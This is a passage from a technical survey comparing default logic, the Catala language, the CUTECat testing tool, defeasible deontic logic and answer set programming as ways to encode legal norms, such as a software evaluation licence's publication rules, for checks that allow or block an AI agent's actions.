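Lawsky illustrates the procedure with two rules. People who live in the United States can normally read, and children under six normally can't. The second rule is the stronger. Henry is five and lives in the United States. The reasoner starts with these facts and tries the stronger rule first. It doesn't contradict them, so the reasoner adopts it and concludes that Henry can't read. The weaker rule would now produce a contradiction, so the reasoner skips it.

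In the variant, Lawsky's reasoner adopts the whole rule as a classical conditional, whereas Reiter's adds only the rule's consequence. This difference matters for a legal check because a classical conditional also works backwards. If the only known fact is that Henry can read, it follows that he isn't under six. In the licence example, a check using the variant could infer from "the agent may not publish" that the vendor hasn't approved, and so treat a legal conclusion as evidence about what happened.

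### Catala's default term

Catala grew out of Lawsky's work. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents the language, which was designed around prioritised default logic and whose syntax lawyers reviewed. The paper's running example is section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code, on the sale of a main home. Subsection (a) exempts the gain from income tax. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exemption at $250,000, (b)(2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and (b)(3) withdraws the exemption from a taxpayer who used it for another sale in the previous two years. Programmers usually test the most specific case first and the general case last, but statutes start with the general case, so a reader who stops after subsection (a) will miss the cap.

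Catala handles this pattern with a default term:

⟨exception₁, …, exceptionₙ | condition :- consequence⟩

An exception may itself be a default term. Each one evaluates either to a value or to ∅ ("empty"), which means that no rule applied. The program evaluates the exceptions first and then follows four rules:

- If every exception is empty and the condition is true, the result is the consequence.
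- If every exception is empty and the condition is false, the result is ∅.
- If exactly one exception has a value, that value is the result.
- If two or more exceptions have values, the result is a conflict error and the program stops.

Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, use a simplified income tax as an example. The rate is 20%, but households earning $10,000 or less pay 10% and households with three or more children pay 15%:

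⟨⟨income ≤ $10,000 :- 10%⟩, ⟨children ≥ 3 :- 15%⟩ | true :- 20%⟩

Putting in the facts for three households gives three terms:

| Household | Term after testing the exceptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000, one child | ⟨∅, ∅ \| true :- 20%⟩ | 20% |
| $8,000, one child | ⟨10%, ∅ \| true :- 20%⟩ | 10% |
| $8,000, three children | ⟨10%, 15% \| true :- 20%⟩ | conflict error |

In Reiter's logic, the third household could have one extension with a rate of 10% and another with 15%, whereas Catala returns no rate.

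If an inner term is empty, the term around it can still supply a value, and the program fails only if it needs a value that no rule supplies. But a conflict stops the program wherever it occurs. Goutagny and colleagues note that two exceptions conflict even when they give the same result.

Under the third rule, once an exception has a value, the program never evaluates the general rule's condition. An exception can therefore apply by mistake in a case that the general rule doesn't cover, unless the programmer repeats the shared condition in the exception.

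### From scattered articles to a tree

In a Catala file, each article of the law appears directly above the code that implements it. The base tax rate might come from the tax code in one file, and the rate for large families from a family code in another. The programmer labels a definition and uses that label in any exception that overrides it. Exceptions can also have labels, so they can have exceptions of their own.

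The compiler arranges all the definitions of a variable in a tree, with the base definition at the root and each exception below the definition it overrides. It then turns each node into a default term with its children as the exceptions, so the whole tree becomes one nested term. It also sorts the variables so that the program computes each one before the variables that depend on it, and rejects circular definitions.

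To resolve the conflict for the third household, someone has to rank the two exceptions. Goutagny and colleagues leave this to lawyers, who might follow precedent and choose the result that favours the taxpayer, in this case 10%. The programmer then makes the low-income rule an exception to the large-family rule.

Lawsky (2026) defends this strictness in *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*. She examines a tax statute that requires inconsistent outcomes for the same facts, and uses an automated theorem prover to help establish the inconsistency. She argues that Congress, the courts or the agencies need to give further guidance when the law is inconsistent in this way, and that the code should contain only the version they have resolved. Catala helps by preventing programmers from implementing some of these inconsistencies. This approach works well for a tax authority, which can obtain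 guidance before it deploys the program, but an agent may encounter the conflict during a task.

### What Catala gives up, and what it gains

Reiter's logic checks a justification against everything the reasoner concludes, whereas a Catala exception tests only one named branch. Merigoux and colleagues write that each definition "is its own world", so Catala detects conflicts only between definitions of the same variable. If one variable records that publication is banned and another that it is required, both can be true without an error.

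Catala also cannot compute priorities between exceptions at runtime. An early version could, but Merigoux and colleagues found its semantics nearly impossible to explain and its correctness very hard to prove. They dropped the feature because the American and French statutes they studied fix their priorities in the text. For an agent subject to several authorities, the ranking of norms may depend on facts, such as which of two orders came later. A programmer can write such facts into the conditions of the exceptions, but Catala has no general rule for ranking norms by date or authority.

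In Catala, the same facts always give either one answer or an error. The language has no general recursion, so its programs can't loop forever. Merigoux and colleagues computed a household's French family benefits in about 150 milliseconds with the interpreter and 0.5 milliseconds after compiling to the general-purpose language OCaml. The interpreter can also log which definition it used at each step and where that definition appears in the statute, so a checker that refuses an agent's action could cite the relevant clause.

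Catala's developers also used a proof assistant to prove that translating default terms into ordinary code preserves their meaning. The proof omits some language features, and the developers compared the production compiler with the proved version by eye. More importantly, the proof doesn't show that the programmer has read the law correctly.

The evidence on that point is mixed. While building the family benefits program, Merigoux and colleagues found that OpenFisca, the software behind the official French simulator, applied an income cap to some overseas families whom the law exempts. They also showed 18 law students with no programming experience Catala code for part of section 121, in which they had deliberately reversed one comparison. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, and two of the seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and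 colleagues call this very encouraging for a two-hour introduction. But the other five would have certified a faulty rule, which is a concern for a check that blocks or allows an agent's actions.

### The publication rule in Catala

The licence's publication rule needs three inputs and one true-or-false output:

```
declaration scope PublicationCheck:
  input evaluated content boolean
  input approved content boolean
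  input commissioned content boolean
  output banned content boolean

scope PublicationCheck:
  label base
  definition banned equals false

  label article_2 exception base
  definition banned
    under condition evaluated
    consequence equals true

  exception article_2
  definition banned
    under condition approved
    consequence equals false

  exception article_2
  definition banned
    under condition commissioned
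    consequence equals false
```

A scope works roughly like a function. This one compiles to the term

⟨⟨⟨approved :- false⟩, ⟨commissioned :- false⟩ | evaluated :- true⟩ | true :- false⟩

If the agent has evaluated the product and has neither approval nor a commission, the output is "true" and the gate blocks publication. If it has exactly one of the two, the output is "false" and publication can go ahead.

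If the agent has both an approval and a commission, the program stops with a conflict error because two exceptions at the same level have produced values. The law itself contains no conflict, since Article 2 allows this agent to publish and Article 4 requires it to. Joining the exceptions' conditions with "or" fixes the error but merges two articles into one piece of code. Making the commission an exception to the approval also works, but it adds a ranking that the licence doesn't need.

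The gate must also distinguish a conflict error from a crash. It should send a conflict in the law to a person and a spurious conflict like this one to the programmer.

Even without the error, the output does not distinguish permission from obligation. It is "false" both for an agent with approval, which may publish, and for an agent with a commission, which must publish.

### Duties, breaches and history

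Merigoux and colleagues describe no construct for obligation, violation, repair or event history. The Catala compiler's documentation points the same way. In the intermediate language that the compiler uses for scopes, it lists three kinds of rule: one defines a variable, one defines a variable in another scope that this scope calls, and one is an assertion, which states a condition that must hold. A programmer who wants duties and breaches has to represent them as ordinary data:

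| Legal feature | What the programmer adds | What the programmer must still ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | An output `required`, true if the agent has a commission | That `required` and `banned` are never both true |
| Violation | An output `breach`, true if the agent publishes while `banned` is true | That every ban and every duty has a test like this |
| Repair | An output `must_remove`, true if the agent published without approval and the material is still online | That removal repairs the right breach, and what follows if the agent doesn't remove it |
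| Event history | Dates or lists of past events as inputs | That the record is complete and survives from one call to the next |

An assertion can cover the first row by stopping the program whenever `required` and `banned` are both true. But the programmer has to think of it, and write another for every pair of duties that might conflict. A logic with obligation and prohibition built in covers all such pairs with one general principle.

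Catala can handle some rules that depend on past events. Section 121 requires the taxpayer to have owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years, and the Catala program receives lists of periods of ownership and residence and adds them up. The licence check could receive the publication date and any approvals in the same way. But the program runs once on the inputs it receives, so other software has to keep the record and call the program again when a deadline passes. Merigoux and colleagues describe a Catala date as a year, a month and a day, which is too coarse for checking the 24-hour limit that an earlier version of the licence set for removing the results.

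Merigoux and colleagues suggest that Catala captures the fundamentals of legal reasoning. The patterns they cite are general rules with exceptions, definitions that appear out of order, and provisions that override one another. These patterns are fundamental to statutes that compute an amount or an entitlement, but a licence that prescribes what to do after a breach needs more than these. The Catala project's introductory book, however, advises caution when automating anything other than taxes or social benefits. In an agent check, Catala fits best as a component that works out amounts and definitions, such as whether a buyer counts as a premium customer, and passes the results to a reasoner that handles duties.

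### Searching for conflicts before deployment

A conflict error during a task is better than a wrong verdict, but it is better still to find the conflict before the agent starts work. CUTECat, the tool that Goutagny and colleagues built for this, uses concolic execution, which combines concrete test runs with symbolic reasoning about the program's conditions:

1. Run the program on some inputs and record each condition that determined the path it took.
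2. Reverse the last of these conditions that has not yet been reversed.
3. Ask a solver for inputs that satisfy the new combination.
4. Run the program on those inputs, and continue until no path is left.

CUTECat covers the simplified income tax program with four cases. It starts with a household that has no income and no children, which owes nothing. Reversing the condition on children gives a household with no income and three children, for which the program reports a conflict. The tool then raises the income to $10,000.01, and the tax is $2,000 with two children and $1,500 with three.

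The licence check has three true-or-false inputs, which give only eight combinations. The two with both approval and a commission produce the spurious conflict. A search of this kind would find the conflict before any agent encountered it.

Goutagny and colleagues tested CUTECat on the French housing benefits program, the largest Catala program then available, with 19,655 lines including the text of the law. They planted faults in 20 copies by removing exceptions, duplicating one or reversing a condition. CUTECat found all 20, in 0.55 seconds on average. However, the researchers had checked by hand that each fault led to a conflict or an unhandled case, which are the errors CUTECat is designed to detect. A wrong percentage that causes no error would go unnoticed unless a lawyer compared the test results with the law. To make that comparison easier, CUTECat uses round sums of money in its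 test cases where possible.

On the full set of rules for rented homes, the tool generated 186,390 test cases in 6 hours and 37 minutes and found one real conflict, between two rules that both applied to people who claim the benefit while sharing a bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand, and the authorities had considered the case unlikely and given no interpretation. Some of the other test cases described impossible households, such as ones living overseas in a housing zone that contains no overseas territory. Programmers can exclude these with assertions once someone with the legal knowledge points them out.

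CUTECat may have missed other errors because it supports lists and dates only in part. When a program uses an operation that the tool can't express to the solver, the tool runs the operation on the current inputs and may miss paths that other inputs would open. A tax program can keep such operations to a minimum, but an agent check that receives its event history as lists and dates relies on them.

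### Catala in 2026

Catala is under active development. A package test log from OCaml (2026) shows version 1.0.0 under test on 19 January 2026, and code.gouv.fr, a French government site that tracks software projects, records code changes as late as 27 May. Version 1.1.0 and a pre-release of 1.2.0 have followed. Catala's *Version 1.2.0* adds a graph that shows every definition of a variable and the exceptions between them, which should make unranked exceptions easier to spot. It also lets an internal variable stay undefined as long as nothing uses it. In a hand-built legal check, a duty that no rule defines could therefore go unnoticed if the programmer forgot to connect it to the verdict.

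The Catala programs researchers have published cover French family and housing benefits, the French minimum wage, and parts of the French income tax and the American tax code. The project's book recommends the language to government agencies and other organisations that run public services such as taxes or social benefits, and suggests other tools for anyone who needs only a simplified model of a law.

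## Defeasible deontic logic with priorities and repair duties

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) has the notions of duty, breach and repair that Catala lacks. Its rules have exceptions, as in default logic, and each rule also creates an obligation, a permission or a plain fact. A stated ranking settles conflicts between individual rules. Much of the work on DDL comes from Guido Governatori, a computer scientist at Central Queensland University, and his co-authors.

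### Facts, rules and rankings

*Stable Normative Explanations* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2022) defines a DDL theory as a triple (F, R, >), where F is a set of facts, R a set of rules and > the superiority relation.

The reasoner takes facts as given, and these can include duties. For example, an encoding of Italian law could contain the duty O(p) as a fact because the constitution or European law imposes it. No rule in the encoding could then defeat that duty.

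Rules differ in strength. Governatori, Palmirani and Asif, in a paper in NLL2FR's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025), distinguish three kinds:

- A strict rule always applies when its conditions hold.
- A defeasible rule applies when its conditions hold, but another rule can defeat it.
- A defeater can block a contrary conclusion but cannot establish one of its own.

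Defeaters are useful when evidence is doubtful. Suppose a signed form normally shows that the vendor has approved publication, but the signature on this form doesn't match. A defeater can stop the reasoner from concluding that the vendor approved, without making it conclude that the vendor refused.

Rules also differ in effect, and a letter on the arrow shows which effect a rule has. A constitutive rule (⇒C) yields a fact, a prescriptive rule (⇒O) yields an obligation, and a permissive rule (⇒P) yields an express permission. As in SDL, a prohibition of p is an obligation of ¬p.

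The superiority relation is a list of pairs such as 2b > 2a, meaning that rule 2b prevails over rule 2a. Someone has to write down each pair, because DDL doesn't derive the ranking from dates or authorities.

### Proving an obligation

DDL marks its conclusions with tags. The tag +∂O p means that the reasoner has proved p obligatory, and −∂O p means that it has shown that no such proof exists. The second tag doesn't mean that p is forbidden. Facts and permissions have their own tags, ∂C and ∂P. SPINdle, a theorem prover that Lam and Governatori published in 2009, returns every statement in a theory with its tags, according to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022).

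Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, compare a DDL proof to an argument. You need an applicable rule for the conclusion, and then you have to answer every rule for the opposite, either by showing that it doesn't apply or by finding an applicable rule that defeats it. In symbols, when the facts don't already settle the matter, the reasoner may conclude +∂O p if

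∃r ∈ R[p]: r applies, and
∀s ∈ R[¬p]: the reasoner can discard s, or ∃t ∈ R[p]: t applies and t > s

Here R[p] contains the rules that support O(p), and R[¬p] contains those that oppose it, including rules that merely permit ¬p. A rule applies when the reasoner has proved all its conditions. The reasoner can discard a rule after refuting at least one of its conditions.

The test for a permission is similar, with two differences. A proved duty to do something also gives permission to do it. And a permission to refrain doesn't count against a permission to act, since an agent can have both.

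Horner and colleagues encode a provision of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code under which a supplier must not close a complaint without, for example, the consumer's consent. In a simplified version:

- c1: complaint ⇒O ¬close
- c2: complaint, consent ⇒P close
- c2 > c1

If there is a complaint and no evidence of consent, the reasoner refutes "consent" and discards c2, so the prohibition stands. If there is consent, c2 applies and overrides the prohibition. Horner and colleagues marked down an encoding that needlessly spelled out the negation of every exception in the general rule.

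### Team defeat and ambiguity

The rule t that defeats an opposing rule need not be the rule r that started the proof. Suppose company policy and a customer contract each forbid an agent to export a dataset. A waiver from the company prevails over only the policy, and the customer's consent prevails over only the contract. If a single rule had to defeat both bans, the agent could never get permission. In DDL, the waiver and the consent together permit the export, because each ban has a permission that prevails over it. Logicians call this team defeat. It suits agents that answer to several parties, none of whom can waive another's rule.

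When two applicable rules conflict and no priority resolves the conflict, DDL refutes both conclusions and discards any rule that depends on either. This is called ambiguity blocking. Suppose an email indicates that the vendor approved publication, a letter indicates that it refused, and neither has priority. The reasoner refutes "approved" and discards the rule that permits approved publication. The ban on publishing therefore holds as firmly as it would without the email.

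An ambiguity-propagating logic treats the email differently. It can't prove that the vendor approved, but that condition has some support, so the permission may still oppose the ban. Because the permission outranks the ban, the reasoner can prove neither the permission nor the ban.

Blocking is the safer choice for a gate in that case, but it can also remove a ban. Suppose staff may read customer records, a stronger rule forbids them to read health data, and the evidence conflicts on whether a record contains health data. Under ambiguity blocking, the reasoner discards the ban and proves the permission. Under ambiguity propagation, the ban still counts against the permission, so the reasoner proves neither. The notes to Governatori's code, *Implementation of Defeasible Logic and Defeasible Deontic Logic in ASP (clingo)*, list both variants for defeasible logic without duties.

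### Duties that follow a breach

Governatori and Antonino Rotolo introduced the operator ⊗ in *Logic of Violations* (2006). In the rule

evaluate ⇒O ¬publish ⊗ remove

the agent's primary duty after an evaluation is not to publish. If it publishes anyway, it must remove the material, and doing so compensates for the breach. Chains can be longer, as when an offender must pay a fine, do community service if he doesn't pay, and go to prison if he does neither.

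Governatori and colleagues let a later element take effect only if the reasoner has proved, for each earlier element c, both that c was obligatory (+∂O c) and that its opposite is true (+∂C ¬c). So if another rule defeats the primary duty, the repair never takes effect.

The second requirement matters when the breach is an omission. To move from the fine to community service, the reasoner needs ¬pay as a proved conclusion, and the absence of a payment record isn't enough. Some other component has to conclude that the offender hasn't paid.

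The data-retention policy, which had the structure of Chisholm's puzzle and gave standard deontic logic so much trouble, needs only ordinary DDL rules:

- r1: ⇒O delete
- r2: delete ⇒O confirm
- r3: ¬delete ⇒O ¬confirm

With the fact ¬delete, the derivation runs as follows:

1. r1 has no conditions and no rule opposes it, so the reasoner proves O(delete).
2. It refutes "delete" and discards r2.
3. r3 applies and nothing is left to oppose it, so the reasoner proves O(¬confirm).

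The agent is in breach of its duty to delete and must not send a confirmation. There is no contradiction, because only an actual deletion triggers r2, not the duty to delete. If the agent proposes to delete the file, the check assumes the deletion, r2 applies, and the agent learns that it must also confirm.

Combining r1 and r3 as ⇒O delete ⊗ ¬confirm gives the same two duties after a breach, but it wrongly treats silence as compensation for keeping the file. The ⊗ operator fits only where the law accepts the later act as a repair. For other contrary-to-duty obligations, a separate rule like r3 is better.

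Forrester's puzzle needs more careful treatment. DDL has a defeasible form of inheritance, which Governatori and colleagues call rule conversion. If all the conditions of a constitutive rule are obligatory, its conclusion is obligatory too, unless a contrary rule prevails. Permissions work the same way. In football, sending the ball over the goal line counts as scoring, so if players may send the ball over the line, they may score.

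Now take a ban on disclosure with encrypted disclosure as the fallback:

- b: ⇒O ¬disclose ⊗ disclose encrypted
- k: disclose encrypted ⇒C disclose

Suppose the check assumes that the agent discloses the data. If the ban holds, the fallback makes encrypted disclosure obligatory, and rule conversion turns k into an argument for a duty to disclose. That argument conflicts with the ban, on which the fallback depends. Because of this circularity, the reasoner can neither prove nor refute the ban when the gate depends on the result. If we add b > k, the ban holds, the duty to encrypt follows from the breach, and no duty to disclose arises.

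### The evaluation licence in four situations

Robaldo and colleagues encode the evaluation licence for SPINdle. The public version of SPINdle has no ⊗, so they write the duty to remove as a separate rule that applies when publication is both prohibited and a fact. They also show the form with ⊗, which leads to this version:

```
1a:                      ⇒O ¬evaluate
1b: licence              ⇒P evaluate
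2a: evaluate             ⇒O ¬publish ⊗ remove
2b: approved             ⇒P publish
3a: evaluate             ⇒O ¬comment
3b: P(publish)           ⇒P comment
4a: commission, evaluate ⇒O publish

1b > 1a     2b > 2a     3b > 3a     4a > 2a
```

The priorities between the rules come from the paper. In all four situations the facts include "licence" and "evaluate", so rule 1b applies and prevails over rule 1a. The evaluation itself is therefore lawful.

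**Unapproved publication.** The additional fact is "publish".

1. 2a applies, because an evaluation has taken place.
2. Nothing supports "approved" or "commission", so the reasoner refutes both and discards 2b and 4a.
3. No other rule opposes 2a, which gives O(¬publish).
4. The agent has published, so the second element of 2a takes effect. No rule opposes it, which gives O(remove).
5. The reasoner has refuted P(publish), so it discards 3b, and 3a gives O(¬comment).

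The agent has violated the licence and must remove the material. If the agent has only proposed to publish, the check assumes "publish", goes through the same steps and blocks the call. Robaldo and colleagues' rules report two violations here, the publication and the missing removal. Their encoding doesn't represent time, so the agent breaches the duty to remove as soon as it publishes.

**Approved publication.** The additional facts are "approved" and "publish".

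1. 2a and 2b both apply and disagree. Since 2b > 2a, the reasoner proves P(publish).
2. No rule for the ban prevails over 2b, so the reasoner refutes O(¬publish).
3. Without a breached ban, the second element of 2a never takes effect, and the reasoner refutes O(remove).
4. P(publish) satisfies the condition of 3b, which prevails over 3a and gives P(comment).

The verdict is "allow", for the results and for comments on them.

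**Publication followed by removal.** The additional facts are "publish" and "remove".

1. As in the unapproved case, the reasoner proves O(¬publish), O(remove) and O(¬comment).
2. "Remove" is a fact, so the agent has fulfilled its duty to remove.
3. Under ⊗, fulfilling that duty compensates for the publication.

The agent complies with the licence again, although its record should still show a repaired violation. SPINdle needs extra rules for the last step. The rules from Robaldo and colleagues treat a violation as uncompensated by default and override that default when a removal has taken place.

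The ban on publishing still applies after the repair, so a gate must block a second publication. An encoding can easily miss this. In Robaldo and colleagues' version in plain answer set programming, a removal compensates for a publication if the same person removed the same results. If that person publishes those results again the next day, the old removal also compensates for the new publication, and the program reports no violation. This is harmless in their setting, where everything happens "now", but in a runtime check it would let repeat breaches through. The gate should therefore test for the prohibition itself and match each repair to one particular breach.

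**Commissioned evaluation.** The additional fact is "commission", and the agent has not published yet.

1. 2a and 4a both apply and disagree. Since 4a > 2a, the reasoner proves O(publish).
2. No rule for the ban prevails over 4a, so the reasoner refutes O(¬publish), and publishing would create no duty to remove.
3. The duty to publish also gives P(publish).
4. 3b therefore applies, prevails over 3a and gives P(comment).

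The gate should allow a call that publishes the results. Until the agent makes such a call, its duty to publish them is unfulfilled, and Robaldo and colleagues' rules report this as a violation.

Step 3 changes the verdict on comments because the plain ASP version lacks the principle that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. In the ASP version, a commission makes publication "obligatory" but not "permitted", so the exception for comments doesn't apply, and the agent must publish its results but may not comment on them. One more rule would fix this, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

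DDL can handle an agent with both an approval and a commission, the case that made the Catala program stop with an error. Rule 4a makes publication obligatory and rule 2b makes it permitted, and these conclusions are compatible.

Without the priority 4a > 2a, the conflict between these rules stays unresolved when a commissioned agent lacks approval. The reasoner refutes O(publish), O(¬publish) and P(publish). A gate that blocks only actions it can prove are prohibited would then allow the publication, as if no norm applied.

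### Conclusions that survive new facts

In the licence, an approval or a commission defeats the ban on publishing, but no further fact in the encoding can defeat the permission that comes from an approval. Governatori and colleagues call a set of facts stable for a conclusion if the conclusion still holds whatever consistent facts you add. Stability would help a runtime check because, once the facts are stable for a permission, the check would need to derive it again only if the rules changed or a fact was withdrawn, such as when an approval is revoked.

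Governatori and colleagues use the example of an Australian law that forbids credit activities without a licence and imposes a civil penalty for violations. A licence-holder may engage in them, and so may an employee acting for a licensed principal. Another rule bans insolvent people. They conclude that holding a licence is stable but the employee's permission isn't, since a ban would defeat it.

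The claim about licence-holders doesn't follow from the priorities they list. A licence-holder who fails to make a required payment counts as insolvent under their rules, so the ban applies. No priority ranks the licence above the ban, so the reasoner can no longer prove the permission. Either the list lacks a priority or the licence isn't stable after all. If experts can overlook this in a theory of seven rules, anyone encoding a statute needs software that searches for such gaps.

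### Running DDL in answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that fit all the rules of a program. Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, presents DDL as an ASP meta-program and evaluates its performance on a set of benchmarks. In a meta-program the legal rules are data, and a fixed set of ASP rules encodes how to reason with them, in this case DDL's proof conditions. Article 2's ban becomes three statements in the syntax that Governatori, Palmirani and Asif describe:

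```
prescriptiveRule(art2a, non(publish)).
body(art2a, evaluate).
compensate(art2a, non(publish), remove, 1).
```

The 1 gives the level of the repair in the chain. A longer chain has further `compensate` statements, numbered 2, 3 and so on.

Unlike SPINdle, the ASP implementation supports compensation directly. Two earlier systems, RuleRS and Regorous, added the compensation operator ⊗ to SPINdle, but Robaldo and colleagues report that neither system's source code is public, whereas the ASP implementation is open source.

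It also accepts variables, so one rule can cover every person and every set of results. The ASP system instantiates the rule by making a copy for each combination. SPINdle accepts only complete propositions, so Robaldo and colleagues had to generate all the copies beforehand with a separate program.

Because SPINdle lacks variables, Robaldo and colleagues also had to write separate rules to detect violations for evaluating, publishing, commenting and removing. In plain ASP they needed only two rules for all acts, one for breached prohibitions and one for neglected obligations. They suggest building violation detection into the reasoner, so that users only have to encode the norms.

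### The dispute over ASP's own semantics

ASP handles exceptions through its stable-model semantics, which tests a candidate set of conclusions much as Reiter's procedure tests an extension. Governatori, Palmirani and Asif write that this semantics is not suitable for reasoning about norms and that DDL avoids its problems, citing Governatori (2024) on weak permission and Governatori and Rotolo (2025) on argumentation about duties. Using ASP to run a DDL meta-program is consistent with their view, because the DDL proof conditions determine the legal conclusions and ASP only computes them.

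The two approaches come apart when norms conflict. Suppose a programmer writes the unranked conflict between Articles 2 and 4 directly in ASP:

```
prohibited :- evaluate, not obligatory.
obligatory :- commission, not prohibited.
```

For an agent with an evaluation and a commission, this program has two answer sets, just as the default theory for these articles had two extensions. DDL gives a single set of conclusions, in which publication is neither prohibited nor obligatory.

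A sceptical reading of the two answer sets still gives a different result from DDL's. Suppose the agent must write a log entry if publication is prohibited and also if it is obligatory. Both answer sets then contain the duty to write the entry. DDL has refuted both the prohibition and the obligation, so it discards both logging rules and derives no such duty. The ASP result seems better if one of the two articles must be valid and we don't know which, while DDL's seems better if the conflict leaves neither in force, since neither condition for logging would then hold.

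The original licence gives no basis for choosing between them, because its exceptions all run in one direction and the plain ASP version therefore has only one answer set. The different verdict on comments comes from a missing rule rather than from the semantics.

Several researchers build deontic systems directly on ASP. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter point out that most deontic logics other than DDL lack defeasibility and efficient provers, and that ASP offers both. They encode norms as weak constraints, which a solver may violate for a penalty, and test the method on well-known paradoxes, including Ross's.

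The retention policy shows how a weak constraint works. If each of its three norms carries a penalty of 1 when broken, an agent that has not deleted the file incurs a penalty of 1 for staying silent and 2 for sending a confirmation, which breaks a second norm. The answer set with the lowest penalty has no confirmation, which is correct. If deletion is still possible, deleting and confirming incurs no penalty. The method therefore ranks situations from better to worse, as Hansson's semantics does. But someone has to choose the penalties, and when two conflicting norms have the same penalty, a solver that returns only one of the best answers chooses between them arbitrarily.

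Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, extend the logic behind ASP. They apply obligation and prohibition only to atoms, as Engesser and Ciabattoni do, and prove that every theory in their logic can be reduced to an ordinary ASP program. They argue that this minimal language handles key problems in defeasible deontic logic. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) also represents deontic logic directly in ASP to resolve the paradoxes.

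Cabalar and Moar built deolingo, a solver for the logic of Cabalar and colleagues. They say it can express defeasible obligations, explicit and implicit permissions, and both factual and deontic detachment, among other problems. The logic also distinguishes dilemmas from contrary-to-duty obligations. In a dilemma, the agent violates the prohibition if it acts and the obligation if it doesn't. The commissioned agent without approval faces such a dilemma under this logic because both norms stay in force, whereas DDL without a ranking derives no duty that the agent could violate.

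## Permissions, silence and default deny

When a reasoner derives neither a duty nor a ban, the gate still has to allow or block the call. This happens with the commissioned agent if nobody has ranked Articles 2 and 4, and with every act the norms never mention. The right verdict depends on what counts as a permission.

### Weak and strong permission

An act is weakly permitted when the reasoner cannot derive a prohibition of it, and strongly permitted when a norm expressly permits it. Standard deontic logic has only weak permission, because it defines P(p) as ¬O(¬p). In DDL, the tag −∂O ¬p marks a weak permission of p, and +∂P p marks a strong one. A strong permission implies a weak one but not the other way round.

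An agent with the vendor's approval has a strong permission to publish its results. It has only a weak permission to send the vendor a list of bugs, because no article of the licence mentions doing so.

According to *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012), most deontic logicians long treated permission as only the absence of prohibition. The paper cites the legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin among the critics of this view, though both also criticized the distinction between weak and strong permission. It isn't obvious what an express permission adds if nothing forbids the act.

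On one view, express permissions mostly serve as exceptions to bans. A sign reading "No admittance. Authorised personnel only" forbids entry in general but permits it for some people, and the permission would make no sense without the ban. Another view, which Governatori and colleagues credit to Bulygin, is that an express permission can block future bans. Suppose the licence expressly permits the agent to quote the product's manual, and a later company policy forbids quoting any vendor's documents. In DDL, the new ban conflicts with the permission, and the reasoner can't derive the ban unless someone ranks it higher.

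How a programmer writes an exception also matters. Suppose drivers must not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign permits it. If the exception is an obligation rule (lights, sign ⇒O U-turn) and outranks the ban, every driver who reaches such a sign must make a U-turn. Writing the exception as a permissive rule or a defeater avoids this. Governatori and colleagues accept both as ways to express a strong permission and see little difference between them. The choice can matter for a gate, however, because a defeater only removes the ban, and a gate that requires a positive permission would still block the act.

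### When one permission depends on another

Robaldo and colleagues call norm 3b of the licence a nested permission, because it permits comments only if the agent may publish the results. In DDL, a programmer can write that condition in two ways:

- Strong: P(publish) ⇒P comment
- Weak: ¬O(¬publish) ⇒P comment

Once the agent has evaluated the product, the two versions can differ only if it has a commission but no approval. Whether it may then comment on its results depends on whether a duty to publish them also counts as a permission to publish them. It does in the form of DDL applied to the licence earlier, so the agent may comment under both versions. In the 2012 logic of Governatori and colleagues, only a permissive rule or a given fact can establish a strong permission, so a duty to publish does not establish one. The agent must still publish its results, but it may comment on them only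 under the weak version.

Suppose the parties delete Article 2 because the vendor no longer minds publication. Nothing then forbids the agent from publishing its results, but nothing expressly permits it either. Under the strong version, the agent may publish its results but still may not comment on them. That can't be what the parties wanted, so the weak version is better here.

The strong version is better when the condition is meant to be a formal authorisation. If only staff whom the company permits to approve payments may see the bank's access codes, a new employee shouldn't qualify just because no rule mentions that employee.

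### "You may do A or B"

Georg Henrik von Wright noticed that if he tells somebody "you may work or relax", he normally means that the person may do either. Logicians call this free choice permission:

P(p ∨ q) → P(p) ∧ P(q)

It looks harmless, but adding it to a logic with the inheritance rule RM leads to this:

1. read the log → (read the log ∨ delete the log) (tautology)
2. P(read) → P(read ∨ delete) (from 1 by RM, applied to permission)
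3. P(read ∨ delete) → P(read) ∧ P(delete) (free choice)
4. P(read) → P(delete) (from 2 and 3)

An agent that is permitted to read the log is therefore also permitted to delete it, or to do anything else. If the norms also prohibit even one action, they are inconsistent.

Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, point out that this problem arises in any logic with RM for permission, even if permission isn't defined as the absence of prohibition, so they drop RM. Their second reason is that a strong permission should come from an express norm, and a norm that permits reading the log contains nothing about deleting it.

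Dropping RM stops the explosion, but free choice still goes wrong when taking one option rules out the other. In another of their examples, a customer whose online purchase doesn't fit may either exchange it or keep it with a partial refund. A customer who exchanges it gets no refund, and one who takes the refund may not exchange it. A customer who is entitled to exchange it and does so must use the original packaging.

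With unrestricted free choice, an agent handling the return would find that a customer who has exchanged the item both may and may not have the refund. Without any free choice principle, it could never derive the permission to exchange, so the duty about packaging would never arise. Governatori and Rotolo propose two restricted rules for strong permission:

- If p ∨ q is permitted and p is forbidden, q is permitted.
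- If p ∨ q is permitted and neither p nor q is forbidden, each of them is permitted.

When the customer exchanges, the refund becomes forbidden, the exchange is permitted, and the packaging duty follows. (Whether "you may have one biscuit" allows two is a further problem, which they leave to other logics.)

DDL can encode the choice without an "or". A programmer can write one permissive rule for the exchange and another for the refund, then add a ban on each that overrides its permission once the customer has taken the other.

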